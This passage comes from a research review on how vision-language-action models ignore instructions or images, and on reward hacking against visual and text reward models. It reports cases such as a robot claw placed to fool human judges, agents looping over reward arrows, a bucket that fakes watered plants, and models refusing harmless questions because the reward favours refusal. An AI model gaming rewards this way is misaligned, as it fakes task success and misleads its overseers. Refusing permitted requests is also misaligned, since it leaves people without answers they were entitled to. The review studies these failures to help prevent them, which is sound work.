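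Let a be the recorded action, v the camera images and ℓ the instruction. The training loss is the average of −log p(a | v, ℓ), where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded action. The loss can fall no lower than the entropy H(a | v, ℓ), which is the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who has both the images and the instruction. A model that uses only the images can get down to H(a | v). The difference between these two limits is the information that the instruction adds about the action:

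I(a; ℓ | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ)

This quantity is symmetric, so it is also the information that the action adds about the instruction:

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a)

The last term can't be negative, so the difference is at most H(ℓ | v). If the scene nearly determines the instruction, H(ℓ | v) ≤ ε for some small ε, and therefore

H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(a | v) ≤ H(a | v, ℓ) + ε

Suppose a robot's training recordings show a table with a strawberry and a lemon, and the instruction asks for the strawberry 99% of the time. Then H(ℓ | v), the entropy of the instruction given the image, is −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01, or about 0.056 nats. Ignoring the instruction would raise a model's training loss by at most that amount. But if the model reproduced the mixture of movements in the recordings, it would fetch the strawberry 99 times out of 100 when someone asked for the lemon. If the recordings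 were evenly split between the two requests, the limit would rise to 0.69 nats.

The bound shows that the shortcut carries little penalty, but it doesn't show that a model will learn it in training. Xu, Zhu and colleagues add that training favours the shortcut because a model that doesn't depend on the instruction is simpler. This is plausible but isn't part of the proof.

The same reasoning works with the roles of word and image exchanged. Let x be the position of the requested object, out of a limited number of places, and r everything else in the images. A model that ignores x loses at most

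I(a; x | ℓ, r) ≤ H(x | ℓ, r) ≤ H(x | ℓ)

If the strawberry was always on the left in training, H(x | ℓ) is close to zero. The model can then treat "strawberry" as an instruction to reach left and do almost as well without looking for the fruit.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, measured how well a robot model can perform without instructions. They trained one version normally and another on images alone, then compared them on several sets of simulated tasks.

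| Tasks | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tabletop tasks | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |
| SimplerEnv, with scenes unlike those in training | Near 0% | 55.2% |

In the LIBERO Spatial, Object and Long tasks, each scene goes with one task, so the instruction adds little information beyond the scene. The ten LIBERO Goal tasks share a scene. If they are equally common, the entropy of the instruction given the image, H(ℓ | v), is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Choosing among the ten tasks at random would succeed about 10% of the time, almost exactly the observed success rate.

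These results show that many robot tests don't require a model to use instructions. They don't show that a normally trained model ignores instructions, since the normal version succeeded on 97.4% of the Goal tasks. They also don't show whether either version had a concept of a bowl or a drawer. To find that out, researchers have to vary the word, the object and the object's usual place independently.

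### Red objects and top objects

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this with two objects, one red and one blue, one above the other. Each instruction identified an object by its colour or position. The test paired these words with layouts they hadn't appeared with in training. For example, "red" had gone with a downward movement in training, but the red object was on top in the test. The robot models had already practised every movement they needed. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model grasped the right object.

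| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" (now on top) | "Blue" (now at the bottom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

GR00T-N1.6 did far worse than chance on both colours, whereas a model that ignored the words and always grasped the same object would have done well on one of them. The word "red" apparently guided the arm to where the red object used to be. Being-H0.5 relied too much on the layout instead, and tended to grasp the top object whatever the instruction. π0.5 was close to chance and often stopped early, perhaps because the word and the image prompted opposite movements.

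The scores alone can't show whether a model lacks a concept or has it but doesn't use it. The paper argues that concepts degrade when developers adapt a vision-language model to control a robot. It reports that shrinking the model InternVL-3.5 from 8 billion to 2 billion parameters cut its score for locating things in pictures from 27.5 to 6.0. Further training raised the score to 29.5, but limiting the model to a single small image, as fast robot control often requires, cut it to 7.5. This evidence is indirect because it comes from questions about still pictures, not from tests of the three robot models.

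Another of the paper's experiments suggests that at least one of the models had a concept of an apple that went beyond "something red in this spot". When the researchers replaced a red apple with a red block in the same place, π0.5 correctly rejected the block in 85% of trials. On a cluttered desk with a new layout, however, all three models often grasped things they should have left alone, such as a computer mouse when the task was to clear away rubbish.

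### Instructions that call up familiar movements

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, altered the instruction or the scene in LIBERO tasks and classified 381 attempts by π0.5. In 69% of them, the robot followed a familiar movement from training: 52% repeated the original task, 15% performed a different familiar task, and the rest mixed the two. When asked to put a plate on a cabinet, for example, it smoothly put a bowl there, as it had in training. The robot did what the new situation required, or nearly did, in 27% of attempts, and its movement was incoherent in only 4%. Excluding changes for which the old movement might still have been right raises the share of familiar movements from 69% to 87%.

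The robot was still using its cameras. When Chen and colleagues moved the requested object by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it. When they swapped it with another object, the arm often went to the requested object's old place and picked up the wrong thing. In nine attempts they made both changes, and each time the arm followed the wrong object to its shifted position. The instruction had selected a familiar movement, and the robot used vision only to adjust it.

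Chen and colleagues then looked for the wrong choice inside the network. They took 45 attempts in which an altered instruction had set off a different familiar task. For each one, they paired the original camera image with each of ten familiar instructions and recorded the internal state this produced. They compared these ten states with the state produced by the altered instruction. The closest match was the task the robot actually performed in 34 of the 45 cases. Comparing only the wording of the instructions identified the right task in 22. (The 34 isn't a measure of how often altered instructions fail, since the robot had switched to another task in all 45.)

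Because a match like this is only a correlation, they also replaced the robot's internal state during one task with one from another task. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, compared with none of 200 attempts without the replacement. The robot never completed the other task, but the replacement also removed its access to the current camera view. These internal states clearly influence where the arm goes. But the experiments don't show whether the network could have found the plate, since a network may select the wrong movement with or without a usable concept of the right object.

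### Tracking an object that has moved

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (November 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues tested six robot models. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another one, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five models almost always went to the requested object's old position. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

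This could happen because either the scene or the instruction triggers a familiar movement. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went where the scene's original task would have taken them. The three models in the π family mostly went to the place where the newly requested object had been in training, whether or not it was there now.

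They then examined how strongly each network's attention heads connect an object's name to different parts of the image. If a network can find a bottle by name, the word "bottle" should draw on the part of the image where the bottle is. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of π0.5's attention from the object's name that fell on the bottle rose from 0% to 30%. Averaged over nine objects, this attention was 6.4 times as strong on the moved object as on the image as a whole. In π0 and π0-FAST, built from the same vision-language model, attention did not follow the object. Both models had lost this ability during their general robot training, before anyone trained them on LIBERO.

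Attention shows where information could come from, but not whether it affects the movement. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about earlier work by Jiang and colleagues, who could read the requested object's identity from a network while the robot arm it controlled reached for something else. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested two routes from the instruction to the action in π0.5. The instruction reaches the part of the network that produces movements either after being combined with the image (the image route) or without the image (the direct route).

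| π0.5 | Reaches to the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 29 |
| Image route blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

(The unaltered figure is 29 rather than 42 because this count excludes cases where the moved object stood in another task's usual place.) The network had located the object and was using its location, but the direct route often overrode that information. With every object in its usual place, 199 of 200 reaches still succeeded when the direct route was blocked. Both routes lead to the same spot in that arrangement, so ordinary tests can't reveal the conflict.

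In π0, blocking either route produced no reaches to the moved object, which is consistent with the model being unable to connect the name to the new location. Results can also differ between objects in one model. π0.5's attention picked out soup and butter by name, but for barbecue sauce it showed little preference for the right bottle. These failures look the same in the models' behavior, so telling them apart requires both tracking a moved object and blocking the routes. Even the positive result shows only that π0.5 could find a named object among a few others in a picture, not that it could tell butter from a convincing plastic replica.

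### Making the shortcut fail in training

More demonstrations of the same kind don't solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues used all of the original LIBERO demonstrations instead of a quarter of them, success after a swap or a changed request stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on familiar tasks. The bounds suggest adding data on which the shortcut fails. A developer can pair one scene with different instructions, each with its own movement, which raises H(ℓ | v). Chen and colleagues say that CAST, a counterfactual labelling method by Glossop and colleagues, takes this approach.

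Chen and colleagues instead keep the instruction and change the scene so that a different movement is right, which raises H(x | ℓ). In simulation, they mirror or shift a scene, transform the recorded movement to match, and keep the result if it works. They also train on each original and its altered version in the same step. For a real robot arm, they collect 400 demonstrations spread over four layouts and compare them with 400 in a single layout.

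Other groups have changed the training method or the way a finished model produces its movements. The table compares success before and after each remedy.

| Remedy | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same instruction in different scenes (Chen and colleagues) | LIBERO with objects swapped | 36% | 59% |
| Same instruction in different scenes (Chen and colleagues) | Real robot, objects in new positions | 3 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
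| Training that favours actions from which the instruction can be inferred (Lian and colleagues) | SimplerEnv | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| Learning movements before instructions (Xu, Zhu and colleagues) | Real robot, unfamiliar objects | 11 of 20, for π0.5 | 17 of 20 |
| Strengthening the image route and removing the direct one (Zhang and colleagues) | LIBERO Object with objects swapped | 16.6% | 40.8% |

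The real-robot gain from varied scenes is the largest, and most of it came from the new data, since the same data without paired training already gave 30 of 40. But new scenes help only if the cameras can capture the difference. When Chen and colleagues mirrored scenes from front to back, the main objects stayed in similar parts of the image while the correct movement changed, and success on familiar tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The gains are also limited to distinctions present in the training data. In one set of tasks, when the instruction named a new destination, the robot wrongly completed the original placement in 3 of 30 attempts, down from 29 of 30. But when the instruction named a new object, the robot still picked up the bowl, because every training instruction in that set was about the bowl. In a repeat of the 381 attempts, the improved model still followed familiar movements 47%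 of the time.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues first train the part of the model that produces movements without giving it any instructions. They argue that if this part starts from random settings and learns everything at once, it settles on the visual shortcut and sends damaging updates back into the vision-language model. If it already knows which movements suit a scene, it can lower the loss further mainly by using the instruction. They compare their method with a separately developed model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this first stage, but their other experiments do support including it.

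A remedy for one shortcut can strengthen the other. In tests by Xu, Zhu and colleagues, the method of Lian and colleagues did better than π0.5 when the request changed, but worse when the objects swapped places (4% against 38% on the Goal tasks). Zhang and colleagues found a smaller trade-off with the model from *APT*, which reached the right object more often than π0.5 after the request changed (50.1% against 44.6%) but less often after the objects moved (54.9% against 62.6%). When they amplified the instruction's whole effect on π0.5, successful reaches for a moved can of soup fell from 21 to 5 out of 50, and the arm mostly went to the butter that now stood in the soup's old place.

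Zhang and colleagues avoid this by treating the two routes separately. At each step in producing a movement, they measure how much the planned motion v changes if they block part of the image route (v_g) or the direct route (v_d), and then use

v + 5v_g − v_d

This method needs no new training, and it lowers success on the original tasks only from 96.7% to 95.2%. For milk, reaches to the moved carton rose from 0 to 46 out of 50. The method did not help with barbecue sauce, presumably because the network had no reliable information about the sauce's location to amplify. It can get a model to use a concept it already has, but training has to supply any concept the model lacks.

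### Keeping "left" and "right" apart

In some systems, pressure to earn reward can change the concept itself. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to play Atari games using written rules such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder". Software supplied the positions of the objects, so the agents didn't have to learn those from images, but they did have to learn what "left of" means. They learned it through a small network that takes the relative position of two objects and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Reward alone doesn't guarantee the right meaning, and an agent could end up with "left" and "right" swapped.

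Their concept aligner uses a language model to write a simple definition of each relation. During training, it compares the learned concept v with this definition g over a grid of positions, and adds a penalty at each point of

−g log v − (1 − g) log(1 − v)

When a point is clearly to the left (g = 1), a concept that outputs 0.95 gets a penalty of about 0.05, while a swapped concept that outputs 0.05 gets a penalty of about 3.0. The penalty can shrink during training so that the agent can adapt the concept to the game.

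In a simplified version of the game Kangaroo with no enemies, agents scored an average of 1,280 without the aligner and between 3,540 and 3,625 with it. Agents with concepts written by experts scored 3,683. Agents that used the language model's definitions unchanged scored only 910 to 1,112, because "left of a ladder" in this game also has to mean "on the same platform". The aligner didn't clearly improve scores in Seaquest or Skiing. Shindo and colleagues describe the swap as a risk but don't report how often it happened, so we can't tell from the higher scores how many swaps the aligner prevented.

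Some wrong concepts remained, typically when the penalty was too weak. One agent's "left of the ladder" concept also responded to positions beside a ladder on another platform. Another agent's "on the ladder" concept favoured the top platform even when the relevant ladder was lower down, probably because reaching the top earned by far the largest reward.

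## What happens when a visual reward is optimised

The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal even though its reward was correct. Developers often can't specify a correct reward. For example, no simple program can determine from camera images whether a robot has fetched a real strawberry. Developers instead use a substitute they can measure, such as a person's judgment or another model's score. Reward hacking occurs when a system increases this measured reward without achieving the outcome developers meant it to measure, or while making that outcome worse.

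*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers trained a robot to grasp objects by having human judges watch a screen and decide whether it was holding one. The robot learned to put its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The judges presumably knew what grasping was and would have sorted ordinary video clips correctly, but the robot still learned a behaviour that fooled them. A model's visual concepts are tested in the same way when a system searches for whatever scores highest on them.

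### When a proxy is safe to optimise

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This condition is demanding, as an example with invented numbers shows.

| Outcome | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Real strawberry | 1 | 1 |
| Plastic strawberry | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

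This proxy ranks the outcomes correctly. But suppose a robot delivers a real strawberry 60% of the time and nothing otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.6 under both the proxy and the true reward. If it switches to delivering a plastic strawberry every time, the proxy reward rises to 0.9 and the true reward falls to 0.1. Expected reward is an average weighted by probability, so a proxy has to get the gaps between outcomes right as well as their order.

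Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose any policy, including ones that act at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or the two always agree about which policy is better. If the system has only a finite set of policies to choose from, useful unhackable proxies exist.

Nearly every proxy is hackable by this standard, so it doesn't help much in identifying the dangerous ones. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict.

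The two definitions can give different results for the strawberries. If the robot could deliver a real strawberry every time, doing so would maximise the proxy, and *Correlated Proxies* wouldn't count that as hacking. If it can deliver a real one at most 60% of the time, it maximises the proxy by delivering plastic ones, and the proxy is hackable under both definitions. Whether a visual reward is harmful can therefore depend on the robot's skill.

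### What a more accurate score is worth

Suppose a model scores objects for how good a strawberry each one is, and its score is the true value plus an error. Let the true value follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the error be independent of it and normal, with mean 0 and variance σ². The expected true value of an object with score z is then

z / (1 + σ²)

If the error variance is 1, on average half of a high score is real and half is luck. If better grounding cuts the variance to 0.25, the real share rises to 80%.

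More search still helps under these assumptions. The object with the best score has an expected true value of m / √(1 + σ²), where m is the expected highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution and increases with N.

| Error variance | Share of a high score that is real | Expected true value, best of 1,000 | Expected true value, best of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.29 | 3.44 |
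| 0.25 | 80% | 2.90 | 4.35 |
| 0 | 100% | 3.24 | 4.86 |

The straightforward gain from better grounding in these figures depends on the error being independent of what the search produces. A plastic strawberry with a true value of 0 and a score of 5 has an error of 5. With a variance of 0.25, that is 10 standard deviations, which would practically never happen by chance, but a system that can build its own objects could make such a strawberry itself.

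Suppose a search covers a million candidates, and 100 of them are plastic strawberries of this kind. With an error variance of 1, about 200 ordinary candidates score 5 or more, and the average true value of all candidates scoring that high, including the fakes, is about 1.8. With a variance of 0.25, only about 4 ordinary candidates score 5 or more, because error raises fewer of them that far, and the average falls to about 0.2. The more accurate score gives a worse result here because it reduces errors on ordinary objects but not on fakes. Grounding that also lowered the fakes' scores would help, but a test on ordinary objects can't show whether grounding does this.

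Research on language models trained with automatic checkers supports this distinction between random and systematic error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes one experiment in which training still worked well when up to 15% of the checkers' verdicts were randomly flipped. In another, the model found answers that a judge wrongly accepted, and training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs. Empty answers made up 88% of those false positives. The review concludes that a systematic error is exploitable if the model can reach whatever triggers it.

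*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) adds that hacking is more common when the same shortcut works across more prompts, and that giving each prompt its own copy of the model removes the effect. These studies concern text, but a visual shortcut could also apply widely, since a convincing plastic strawberry would work in many different rooms.

### From CLIP to robot judges

Vision-language models have been used as rewards for only a few years. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used CLIP to calculate the reward at each moment as the cosine similarity between the vectors for the current image and a short description of the goal. A developer could also describe a neutral scene, such as an empty pedestal, to make the score depend more on how the goal differs from that scene. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues,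 2023) found that larger models gave more accurate rewards and produced more capable agents.

Newer reward models estimate from video how far a robot has got with its task. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) used 22 models to score robot videos from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Their own 8-billion-parameter model was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.85 for Gemini 3 Pro. They also trained a real robot arm with some of the models and tested each resulting policy 20 times per task.

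| Source of reward | Moved a toy monkey onto a towel | Opened a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

More accurate rewards helped here. In simulation, too, the accuracy of a reward model correlated with the success of the robot it trained (r = 0.83). But that accuracy depended heavily on examples of failure. Most robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues created examples of failure by pairing a video with a different instruction or by cutting the video short. Without these examples, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

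An average error doesn't show how often a model accepts failures as successes, and those are the errors a system under training can exploit. Few of these studies report that rate directly. *FailBench* (2026), for example, compares 13 detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on successes and on failures. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 90% might accept none of the failures or 20% of them. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a small vision-language model said "yes" too often when asked for a plain yes or no. Counting an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the false positives. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), false positives were so frequent that a robot trained on them never learned to assemble a nut.

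Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, come closer to measuring exploitation. They trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, with a model's estimate of progress as the only reward. Robots trained with GPT-5 succeeded at least half of the time on 7 tasks, compared with 5 for Gemini 3 Pro and 24 for SOLE-R1, a model they built for the purpose. GPT-5 and Gemini failed mostly because the robot found ways to get high scores without doing the task. In a review of 100 attempts, imagined success was the main error in 42% of GPT-5's failures, 38% of Gemini's and 9% of SOLE-R1's. These are shares of each model's failures, not false-positive rates. Sometimes the models mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, much as the people judging the robot claw had. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, so these results are a poor guide to how often the best current models make such mistakes.

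The problem also occurs outside robotics. *OSReward* (2026) tests models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. In one case, a plausible spreadsheet formula and a successful save distracted the judge from the formula's result, which was zero even though the data on the screen weren't.

### More successes and more wrong drawers

A rising success rate doesn't rule out reward hacking. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and counted opening the upper drawer instead as a wrong-object failure. They compared training on scores from Robometer, a vision-language reward model, with training on the simulator's own record of whether the middle drawer had opened.

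| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% |

Robometer had also seemed accurate enough to trust because, given a random success and a random failure from the untrained arm, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time. But in most failures the arm achieved very little, which made them easy to score. When the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time. On one set of recordings, a success detector based on Robometer accepted 89% of wrong-drawer attempts and only 73% of real successes.

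Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the original policy. If π₀(τ) is the original probability of an attempt τ, r(τ) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives the attempt a probability proportional to

π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β)

When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong drawers and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures.

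If every attempt received the average score for its type and 1/β were 2, the weights would be 0.172 × exp(1.28) ≈ 0.62 for successes, 0.141 × exp(1.22) ≈ 0.48 for wrong drawers and 0.687 × exp(0.36) ≈ 0.98 for other failures. After dividing by their total, successes rise from 17.2% to 30% of attempts and wrong drawers from 14.1% to 23%, while other failures fall from 68.7% to 47%. Wrong drawers become more common even though Robometer gives successes a higher average score. Unless opening the wrong drawer does harm of its own, this might not count as hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, because the trained arm succeeds more often than the original one.

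A second task was closer to the strawberry problem. The arm had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with a cube of a slightly different red nearby. In one arrangement, training on Robometer raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. When the two cubes swapped places, the same training cut that share from 18% to zero. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks that used the cube from one position, whichever cube was there. Based on success rates from the second arrangement alone, Robometer would have appeared able to tell the two reds apart.

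Luo and colleagues scored attempts from the untrained policy to predict which arrangement would fail. They were right in all nine comparisons, and they made seven of the predictions before training. The check needs a few hundred attempts, while one training run needs 5,040. However, someone has to think of the wrong outcome in advance and label it. The check could also miss a trick that the untrained policy never tries, such as hiding an object behind the gripper.

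The researchers also found a fix. After each simulated attempt, software returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting place, rendered the images again, and gave the new images to Robometer. These showed any wrongly moved drawer or cube back where it began, so moving it earned little reward. In the arrangement that had failed, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. The training also helped a real arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% after ordinary Robometer training. But the fix works because the simulator already has a record of which object is which, a distinction that Robometer failed to make from the images.

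### Rewarding answers about pictures

Models that answer questions about images can also earn rewards without using the images properly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) surveys such cases. Some models guess the answer from the wording of the question and invent visual details to support it. Others, when asked to draw a box around an object, draw one around the whole picture, which guarantees that the object is inside. Some image generators also exploit their rewards, producing three-dimensional figures with a face on every side because the reward model scores only flat views.

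Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how the choice of reward affects hacking. They trained versions of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. They compared three rewards:

- The outcome-only reward depends mainly on whether the model refused and whether the example was labeled risky.
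- The answer-aware reward adds points for using words from a reference answer.
- The evidence-aware reward also adds points for naming things on a list of the image's contents, and deducts points for words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

The table shows the percentage of responses that counted as hacking, which included needless refusals, stock phrases and answers that ignored the image.

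| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Evidence-aware, with keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

The outcome-only reward encourages refusals. A model gets 3 points for refusing a risky request and loses 3 for answering it. On a harmless request, it gains 1.5 for answering and loses 1.5 for refusing. Refusing therefore has the higher expected reward whenever the probability that a request is risky is above one third. Larger models may hack less partly because they are less often unsure about the risk. But increasing the size from 8 to 32 billion parameters helped little, and 54.9% of the largest model's responses were still worse than those it gave before this training. Adding examples with unclear risk raised the smallest model's hacking rate to 48.1%.

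Yao and colleagues also found that hacking was more common among responses that the reward preferred to the model's earlier ones. They conclude that training creates new failures. The comparison shows that the reward favoured hacked responses, but some of the earlier responses may have been hacked too.

In a separate test, a model answered questions about charts that contained the information it needed, but the reward depended only on the format of its answers. Its reward rose by a factor of 4.7, while its accuracy rose by a factor of only 1.1.

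The keyword check for visual evidence made hacking more common than the answer-aware reward did at every size. The keyword lists had about 19 items per image, and the bonus grew with the square root of the share mentioned, so naming five items earned about half of the full bonus. A model could increase its reward by listing objects without using them in its answer, for instance by adding a mention of knives in the image to a stock refusal.

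On the chart questions, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a much larger vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, which judged whether the image supported each response. Hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only if the check on it is reliable. This is plausible, but they used the keyword check and the model judge on different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the check.

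The measurement is also a problem, because the "oracle" that decides what counts as hacking is itself a vision-language model, the same Qwen3-VL-235B that served as the judge in the chart training. A model that learned to satisfy this judge could score better with the oracle without using the charts any better. The results of the safety experiments are more trustworthy, because there the oracle took no part in training and was given the risk label and a reference answer. It would still count a hacking response as honest if it failed to detect the hacking.

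### Agents that work only with text

Reward hacking doesn't require images. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a set of small grid games into text for language models to play. Each game meant to test for reward hacking has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted.

In a boat race, the agent gets points for crossing arrows around a track, but the designers want it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth over one arrow. In another game, the agent should water tomatoes but can use a bucket that makes them all appear watered, much like the paper held in front of Cohen's camera. In that game, GPT-5-mini's observed reward was 13.3 and its hidden reward was 3.4.

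The agents' instructions left out the aim of each game, which may explain some of these failures. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model to complete laps, its hidden reward in the boat race rose from −9 to 22, though a perfect score would be about 45.

They then trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters directly on the observed reward. In the boat race, the 7 and 14 billion parameter models reached an observed reward of about 22 while the hidden reward stayed near zero. None of the models had shown such a gap before training. A longer memory of past moves, more precise credit for individual steps and prompts that encouraged exploration didn't solve the problem in the games where Çağatan and Zhao tried them.

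Better perception would probably not have helped in the boat race, because the text already gave the position of every arrow and the agent still earned reward for crossing them. In the tomato game, the bucket does change what the agent observes, but a picture could be wrong in the same way. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that their games would be easy to adapt for vision-language models, but they tested only text. Their results can't serve as a baseline for those of Yao and colleagues, because the two studies used different tasks, rewards and measures of hacking.

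### Changing only the grounding

No published experiment appears to vary visual grounding alone and then measure reward hacking. Such an experiment would need two reward models of the same size and with the same text training, only one of which had learned to connect words with images. Both would have to score the same attempts at a task, perhaps from written descriptions, since a text-only model can't process video. Researchers would then train identical agents against each reward model, with the same amount of optimisation, and measure the results without relying on another vision-language model. Comparing small and large models doesn't isolate the effect of grounding, because they differ in many other ways.

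The closest test is by Schroeder and colleagues, who retrained SOLE-R1 without its general examples of spatial relations and of changes between images, such as whether one object is behind another or has moved. Robots trained with this version succeeded less often and hacked the reward more. For instance, the model more readily mistook partly hidden objects for grasped ones. This is good evidence that training on spatial relations can make a visual reward harder to exploit. But both versions started from the same vision-language model, which had already learned from images, and removing the examples also removed practice in reasoning about them. Hacking also increased when the researchers kept those examples but removed realistic recordings of failed attempts, which showed the model what it looks like when a gripper is close to an object but hasn't picked it up.
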